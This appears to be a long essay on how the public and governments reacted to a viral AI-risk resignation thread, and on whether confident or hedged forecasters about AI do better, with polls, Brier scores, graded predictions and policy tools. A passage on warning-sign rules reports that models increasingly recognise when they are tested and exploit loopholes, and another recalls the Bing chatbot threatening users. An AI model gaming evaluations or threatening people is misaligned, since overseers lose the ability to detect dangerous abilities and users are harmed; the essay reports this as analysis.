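The public had grown more hostile to AI before the resignation. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

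Pollsters also asked about extinction before and after the thread. YouGov (2023) surveyed more than 20,000 adults soon after ChatGPT's release. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News poll from October 2025, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of registered voters taken three months before the thread. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a new poll eight days after the thread, and the Quinnipiac University Poll published the last of these, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September.

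| Date | Source | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May and June 2026 | Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| *Coxon's thread, 8 September 2026* | | | |
| Mid-September 2026 | Common Dreams | They fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
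| Late September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The difference between the last two rows may not be an effect of the thread. The figure had already moved from 53% to 27% between October 2025 and June 2026, which must be mostly due to differences in wording and in who answered. For example, "likely" is a much stronger word than "could". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appears to cover the same mid-September poll but describes the result more mildly, saying that about two thirds saw a moderate risk.

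Quinnipiac asked in March, and again after 8 September, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, despite a thread with 169 million views and three weeks of headlines. The question isn't about extinction, and opinions about daily life may be harder to shift.

Most people did not adopt Coxon's particular worry either. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred that they slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that the public wanted AI slowed but not stopped.

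The headlines seemed to show what Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, becomes more plausible to people because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. In a preference cascade, people reveal what they already believed. The public's part looks more like a preference cascade, because the polls give little sign that the thread changed many minds. Many Americans had already told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but they had not treated it as urgent before September. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues.

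The one clear change in belief took three years. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Jacobson and colleagues found that state legislators compromised less once AI had become a party issue, so the gap between liberals and conservatives may matter more to Congress than the overall level of fear.

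### What governments did

Coxon's thread led the speaker of New York's city council to ask him to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of the largest AI companies, as the council considered a package of safety bills (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited him with uniting three U.S. senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, where Kokotajlo testified, was about the Hugging Face break-in and owed more to that than to the thread.

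The White House responded less than Congress did. A photo with Serazio's article shows Trump holding a press briefing with Amodei and other AI executives on 29 September, after a meeting about AI. But that month he still cited the American lead as his reason not to slow down. In mid-September, according to paddo, the government's scheme for reviewing new models was still voluntary and unpublished.

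*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others.

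None of the three proposals has become law. Congress rarely passes anything important in three months, so this is not yet evidence that the attention was wasted. The proposals also go well beyond the voluntary testing that Trump had accepted in the spring. The break-ins gave Congress its own reasons to act, so it would be hasty to credit the proposals to Coxon. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what he asked for, because it would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

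## Are confident forecasters right more often, and do errors cost them?

Nobody can score Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction yet, but researchers have checked enough other forecasts to compare confident forecasters with cautious ones. The longest record is of forecasts about politics and economics.

### Tetlock's study of experts

During the Cold War, the psychologist Philip Tetlock heard renowned experts make authoritative but contradictory predictions about the Soviet Union. No counter-argument seemed to change the experts' minds. He decided to test such experts, and over 20 years he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 people who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), a magazine article reposted by A Medley of Potpourri.

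Most questions had three possible answers. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them, so giving an answer seven points meant the expert thought it had a 70% chance.

Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts picked the right answer less than a third of the time, and the journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote that a chimpanzee throwing darts would have beaten most of them. According to Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, years of experience and even access to classified information made almost no difference to their accuracy.

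The experts' accuracy did depend on how they thought. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it to everything, from "foxes", who know many small things and tolerate ambiguity and contradiction. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew enough to build an elaborate case for their big idea.

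More famous experts tended to make worse forecasts. Swedroe calls fame the only predictor of accuracy, but thinking style predicted it too. CXO Advisory more accurately says that forecasters who were more prominent in the media were also more overconfident. Journalists may prefer guests who sound sure, or experts may learn to sound sure because it brings invitations, and we can't tell which from a correlation. Tetlock blames the media at least partly. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that an expert who wants a lot of media attention should not be diffident.

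The main criticism of the study is that it makes experts look worse than they are. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2007 that Tetlock had chosen hard questions and left out the many easy ones that experts would get right and the public would not. Tetlock's data partly support this objection, because Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, complains that commentators rarely mention this result. But well-informed people from other fields did about as well as the specialists, so specialist knowledge added more confidence than accuracy. The questions were about elections and growth rates, not inventions, so the result may not apply to AI researchers who forecast AI.

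### The Brier score

Forecasters who give probabilities can be wrong by degrees. The Brier score measures this as the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens seven times in ten, and each of three forecasters gives one fixed probability every time.

| Forecast | Squared gaps, seven times it happens | Squared gaps, three times it doesn't | Brier score |
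|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 7 × 0.05² = 0.0175 | 3 × 0.95² = 2.7075 | 0.2725 |
| Always 70% | 7 × 0.3² = 0.63 | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | 7 × 0.5² = 1.75 | 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who says 95% each time but is right only seven times in ten scores worse than one who always says 50%, which gives no information. But an audience that only counts hits will see that the bold forecaster was right as often as one who said 70%, and sounded more sure.

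If an event happens with frequency *p* and a forecaster always says *f*, the average score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The *p*(1 − *p*) part comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. Here, with *p* = 0.7, it is 0.21. The (*f* − *p*)² part is the penalty for bad calibration, which is 0.0625 for the forecaster who says 95%. Needless hedging can add the same penalty. Someone who always said 70% about an event that happened 95 times in 100 would also add 0.0625 to their score.

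Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that before the 2016 American election the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. When she lost, a 70% forecast had a squared error of 0.49 and a 98% forecast had one of 0.96. Someone who remembered only that the experts had expected Clinton to win would have missed this difference.

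### Predictions about AI that have come due

Few public predictions about AI include a probability, so someone has to judge whether they came true, which can be hard even when the speaker is blunt. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025, when American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading images is one part of a radiologist's job, so even a correct forecast about the software would not have settled whether to train more radiologists.

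Dario Amodei made a more precise forecast on 10 March 2025. He said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how. Fortune (2025) quoted him correctly, but dropped the "may" in a photo caption, which stated that AI would be writing all code within a year.

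He did not say whose code he meant, but the forecast failed for the software industry as a whole. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of American programmers' Python functions at the end of 2024. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, cites a measurement across 4.2 million developers that put AI's share of production code at 26.9%.

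Estimates of how much of Anthropic's code AI wrote varied by source. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction that AI would write 90% of code was "absolutely true" at Anthropic, then said that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, thought the share was closer to 50% of the lines that engineers merged into shared code. He expected it to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool put the company's share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune (2026)). In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026)).

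The January figure is higher than the September one, so they probably measure different things. Still, the forecast came true for Anthropic, a few months to a year late. In March 2026, a blogger who had expected the forecast to look laughable decided that Amodei had been inexact but not badly wrong (Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026)).

The milestone also meant less than many people assumed. Greenblatt guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Amodei called the measure "a very weak criterion" in an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He complained that people thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

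Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded predictions from several camps, including one of her own.

| Who made the prediction | What they predicted | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025 | False |
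| Miles Brundage, 2025 | AI able to cause a very serious incident would arrive that year | Likely false |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | By the end of the year, no system would solve more than four of a set list of tasks | Correct |
| Taylor, 2023 | Some word puzzles that are easy for people would probably still defeat AI in 2025 | False |

Most of the predictions Taylor graded expected too much of AI. She warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to be impressed by AI, so her sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Some of the misses were early rather than simply wrong. AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026. Another forecaster had expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%, but eleven months later Anthropic reported 74.2% for one of its models.

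Both enthusiasts and sceptics have a poor record on driverless cars. Musk called them almost a solved problem in 2015, which Thais (2024) reasonably presented as hype in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*. But Thais also wrote that safe and reliable driverless cars were not on the immediate horizon. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, made the same point: "We're still waiting." By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, although California had just barred them from freeways.

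### How careful forecasters did

Careful forecasters also made errors, and on AI they mostly underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

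Four of the questions concerned AI test results. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the subject experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Scored as a yes-or-no question, a 2.3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups had expressed their uncertainty in numbers, as recommended, but an enthusiast who was certain AI would win gold would have scored far better on this question.

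The experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about other technology, so they were not just gloomy about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

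The same thing happened in 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos had already reached about three hours.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people on their forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to outdo workers at every task.

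| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

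Even this unusually bullish group underestimated revenue by nearly half, and it overestimated how much the public would worry. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the test scores no better than people who expected them later.

The forecasts about what AI could do were better than the ones about how people would respond to it. One evaluator, who used a language model to grade Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, had the same impression, but also thought the scenario had underestimated AI's abilities (*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*). The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, got 33 of its 69 predictions right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. With half credit for partly right predictions, it scored 75% on what the industry would do and 38% on each of geopolitics and investment. These figures are rough, because it made only four predictions in each of the last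 two areas and its own staff did the grading. But the most influential confident stories, about jobs, a race with China and human extinction, all depend on how people and governments will behave.

### Why errors seldom cost much

Hinton won a Nobel prize eight years after his remark about radiologists, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was citing his authority on extinction. Amodei's forecast passed its six-month limit in September 2025, and soon afterwards The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade it. Claude gave it an F. The missed forecast did not put investors off. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that the company was worth $183 billion that December, and by the following June it was worth $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). Investors overlooked the missed deadline because Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

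In laboratory experiments, listeners rate a confident adviser lower after seeing the adviser make an error, but errors in AI forecasts are hard to see. A forecaster can usually dispute what the words meant, as with the prediction that AI would write "90 percent of the code". Many forecasts look decades ahead, and forecasters also move their dates. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably outdo any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and would come the next year "for sure", and he later extended the date to 2027.

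Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed rarely concluded that their theory was wrong. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that something unforeseeable had intervened, or that they were only off on timing, which was also Hinton's defence. The timing defence is hard to judge because it is sometimes correct. The State of AI Report found that its own misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but that took until 2022. Still, a forecaster who can always blame timing never has to admit being wrong, and someone who stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have suffered from the error even if only the timing was off.

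Meanwhile, boldness brings immediate rewards. Thais describes a "novelty trap" in which researchers are offered plenty of money but have little time to show results, so they exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down safety and reliability problems. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on an image-recognition test to improve its marketing.

Safety advocates compete for donations, readers and invitations to testify. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in their newsletter that people who talk up AGI have steered a lot of money into making it safe. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, an advocate can say the warning helped prevent it, and nobody can test that claim. Kokotajlo openly revised his forecast dates and still got a hearing in the Senate.

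Sceptics also have an audience, including readers tired of hype and officials who would rather not change their policies. For example, Sriram Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI suited the White House he worked for. Sceptics can also say "not yet" every year without penalty until the year they are wrong, and by then people are usually arguing about a different limit.

Some people do publicise their own mistakes. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* included one by its editor, Shakeel Hashim, who wrote on 30 June that AI safety kept losing every major policy fight. The Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws the next day.

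### Sincere belief and inside knowledge

Rewards can keep bad forecasts in circulation without anyone lying. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many AI researchers believe their own overconfident predictions, and they look for the reasons in the field's history. Neural network researchers heard for decades that their methods would never work, then proved the doubters wrong, so they tend to dismiss new doubters. They have also seen one general method solve many different problems, so they may underrate what is particular about a profession they have never practised. Hinton's remark about radiologists fits this explanation well.

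Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also thinks that Jacob Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball is right that this needed no inside knowledge, since the break-in had been in the newspapers.

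Insiders do know some things early, though. Anthropic's staff could watch the share of research that Claude led rise from almost nothing in February 2026 to 26% in August, and the public learned of it in September. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the company argued at the time for narrowing "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". In the 2022 tournament, AI's progress surprised the subject experts less than it surprised the superforecasters. Todd's scoring of company leaders is slight evidence against an insider advantage. Listeners have good reason to give insiders extra weight on what models will be able to do in the next year or two, but much less reason on what will happen to radiologists.

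Amodei is also the best example in favor of hedgehogs, the forecasters who rely on one big idea. By his account, he has believed since 2017 that more computing power and data make AI better at almost everything, and events have mostly gone his way, while many foxes, who draw on many ideas, were wrong. He told Patel that when he first saw the evidence in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance, when almost everyone else gave it far less. His view was bold compared with other people's, though he was far from certain. But anyone who cites him now is choosing him with hindsight. The promoters of expert systems in the 1980s also had one big idea, and their predictions failed.

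Past accuracy does not yet help us judge forecasts of the danger that Coxon and Hubinger described. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how well participants in its tournament had done on the short-term questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

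## Can hedged claims be given more weight?

Forecasters who admit their doubts often attract less attention than confident ones, but governments still have to make decisions using uncertain evidence. Scientists and policy analysts have developed ways to do this, such as giving words like "likely" fixed meanings, planning for several possible futures, choosing policies that don't depend on one forecast being right, and agreeing in advance how to respond to warning signs.

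### A fixed vocabulary for doubt

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a scale of likelihood words. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "virtually certain" means a probability of 99–100%, "very likely" means 90–100%, and "likely" means 66–100%. The scale makes it harder for authors to use vague words to avoid committing to a probability.

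Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms, though. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested people in 24 countries and 17 languages. When told it was "very likely" that heat waves would become more frequent, only a small minority took this to mean a probability above 90%, as the IPCC intends, and most put it at around 70%, according to Fordham Now, a university news site. People generally underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. The panel's firmest findings therefore sound weaker than it intends, a problem avoided by someone who flatly states that heat waves will increase.

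Showing readers the conversion table helped only slightly. Printing the numbers next to the words worked better, and for the most extreme words it doubled the share of readers who understood them as the IPCC intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of giving readers the numbers on 924 people, using the American intelligence agencies' scale. Readers understood the words much better only when the numbers appeared in brackets in the sentence. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow the range when their data allowed it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". In the experiments on official statistics, numerical ranges reduced trust in the speaker only slightly.

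Even professionals disagree about what words like "likely" mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them considered an avalanche likely if 8 slopes in 100 would slide.

A strict scale can also keep useful findings out of a report. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the IPCC should routinely use "more likely than not", the standard courts use. A 60% chance of serious damage matters to a minister, even though it is below the threshold for "likely".

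The IPCC's vocabulary for likelihood would be less useful for AI. The panel generally gives a likelihood only when it has high confidence in the evidence, and few forecasts about AI in 2040 would qualify. Agreeing on what "likely" means also wouldn't resolve experts' disagreement about which outcomes are possible.

### How the AI safety report handles disagreement

The closest equivalent to the IPCC's reports for AI is the series that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. It often states plainly that experts disagree and explains what they disagree about.

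For example, some experts think it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others think this could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Economists disagree about jobs partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. In forecasts given in the report, the median estimate of the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

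Explaining why experts disagree helps a minister more than averaging their views, because it shows which evidence to look for. But readers can't tell whether "some experts" and "others" means an even split or a handful of dissenters.

The report also went out of date quickly. It covered evidence published before December 2025, when AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person about half an hour. It projected that AI could manage tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continued. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had already reached about three hours.

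### Several futures instead of one

Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible, and each comes with a historical comparison. For example, aircraft speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off, while DNA sequencing improved at an accelerating rate for two decades.

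*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five longer stories about the future, each with two endings. The stories differ in whether AI automates AI research and whether one dominant actor controls the most advanced AI. They are meant to let officials test a policy against a range of futures.

In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data, and a fictional company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares fall and most people have time to adapt. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and criminals use copies without safeguards to attack shops and city governments. A sceptic who accepts the data shortage can therefore still end up planning for a disaster.

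In the "Plateau" scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026, which did not happen. An official who had planned only for that scenario would have been unprepared, but one who had planned for all five could drop it and keep the other four. It is hard, however, to get readers to remember more than one future. AI 2027 had two endings, and many readers remembered only the year in the title.

### Choosing a policy that can survive a wrong forecast

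Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for situations where nobody can agree on the odds. Analysts simulate how a proposed policy would perform in many futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise it until it does tolerably well in most of them. American water planners have used the method for the Colorado River, because they can't know how much rain will fall or how much water people will need.

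One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a particular future than the best available policy would. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three AI policies, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | AI progress continues | AI progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave companies alone | 10 (0) | 4 (5) | 0 (10) | 10 |
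| Require tests and reports, and prepare emergency powers | 8 (2) | 7 (2) | 6 (4) | 4 |
| License every advanced model | 3 (7) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 7 |

The policy of tests, reports and emergency powers is second best in every future, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. Nobody certain about the future would choose it, because someone sure that progress will stall would leave companies alone, and someone sure of either of the other futures would want licences. The method gives officials a definite recommendation despite the uncertainty, which they can use more easily when busy than a list of possible outcomes.

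The recommendation depends on judgements that people can dispute. Minimising regret ignores how likely each future is, and if the three futures were equally likely, licensing would have a slightly higher average score (7.3 against 7). If licensing did less damage when progress stalled, scoring 7 instead of 3, its largest regret would be only 3 and it would become the recommended policy. Whoever chooses the list of futures can also strongly influence the result. If someone added a future in which anything short of licensing leads to extinction, the other two policies would have enormous regret, however unlikely that future is. People who disagreed about its likelihood would then argue about whether it belongs on the list.

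Water planners can simulate a river, but analysts have no comparable model of how AI will affect a society, so their scores are largely guesses.

### Rules that respond to warning signs

Governments and companies can also agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. One person may think AI will soon help amateurs make biological weapons, and another may think it never will. Without settling that disagreement, they can still agree that a company must add safeguards if its tests show that a model could give amateurs that help.

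There is some evidence that such commitments affect behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans to manage the risks of their most capable models. Several developers also released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

But most such plans are voluntary, and the tests are becoming less reliable. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. The approach also works only if the warning sign appears early enough for people to respond.

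### How much evidence is enough?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. If governments act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues proposed a high standard of evidence for policies that commit governments heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are hard to measure, and a record without accidents can be misleading, as it was for the space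 shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. To show how similar the language can be, they quote a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco alongside a 2024 letter against an AI bill, without saying at first which is which. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong, since people can honestly ask for more evidence when there isn't much.

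The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues make is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. The paper lists fifteen process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues think the burden on companies would be small, but independent assessments take time and money, and a government could still design them badly.

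By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group had moved close to this position. They acknowledged the tobacco precedent and wanted governments to require companies to disclose more about safety, encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect independent researchers. They still put more weight than Casper and colleagues on measuring marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues think estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. The two groups mostly agree about collecting evidence, but disagree about how much a government needs before restricting AI.

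### The case for blunt speech

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that people who fear extinction should stop softening their warnings. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Someone who believes this but calls AI a serious risk that deserves further study would mislead listeners, who would reasonably conclude that the speaker wasn't very worried. Such mild language would also make the institute's proposed remedy, an international halt, seem absurd.

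MIRI argues that audiences notice when someone is managing them and respect people who state their views directly. Soares adds that if a speaker seems embarrassed to mention extinction, listeners will feel free to dismiss it. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can say so without apology. Gaertig and Simmons's experiments support this, because participants disliked advisers who sounded unsure of themselves but didn't mind uncertain forecasts. Blunt speech may also help worried colleagues speak up, as Evan Hubinger did after Jacob Coxon resigned.

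The other argument for bluntness is that people usually drop hedges when they repeat a claim. Readers dropped Coxon's "could", and a photo caption in Fortune dropped Dario Amodei's "may". Trade journalists did something similar to the evidence dilemma. *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, in Government Transformation, explains the dangers of acting too late and too early, but its headline mentions only the danger of being too slow. A speaker who knows this will happen has good reason to word the main point so that it still holds without its qualifiers.

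The influence of confident stories doesn't mean that speakers should leave out their doubts. A number in the main sentence is more likely to be repeated than a caveat three paragraphs later. Hubinger's 10% reached the headlines, though one writer turned it into a threat. Speakers can also separate what they think they know from what they don't, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They refuse to predict when superintelligence will arrive but are sure that building it would kill everyone.

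That certainty far exceeds the odds the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even to smaller disasters. MIRI has a strong argument for saying plainly what one believes, but listeners can't tell from plain speech whether the belief is right. If sceptics and company heads followed the same advice, a minister would hear blunt, contradictory predictions.

### A position between the camps

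Some researchers are trying to make a more qualified view as recognisable as the confident ones. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Their chart plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects.

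Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company heads in the corner for people who think AI has great power and faces few obstacles. They also put some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because those critics treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe. The opposite corner is for people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the corner for people who take both the power and the obstacles seriously, and they think few people belong there.

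Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

Narayanan and Kapoor now go further than in their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", in accepting that institutions need dramatic change. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, the most neglected defence. Stronger cybersecurity, for example, would be useful whether AI progress stalls or accelerates, so it resembles the second-best policy in the regret table. Resilience would help much less if MIRI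 is right, because society could not recover from extinction.

Their chart also simplifies the views of the people they disagree with. Someone can believe that institutions will probably slow AI's effects and still want to slow its development, in case they don't. The claim that human change sets the pace is also a firm prediction, and it could be wrong if AI learns to do the slow work of reorganising companies and running trials.

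Kapoor and colleagues are testing part of their view. They think AI is improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, which would limit its ability to automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. The team will repeat the tests as models improve, so others can see whether the gap closes.
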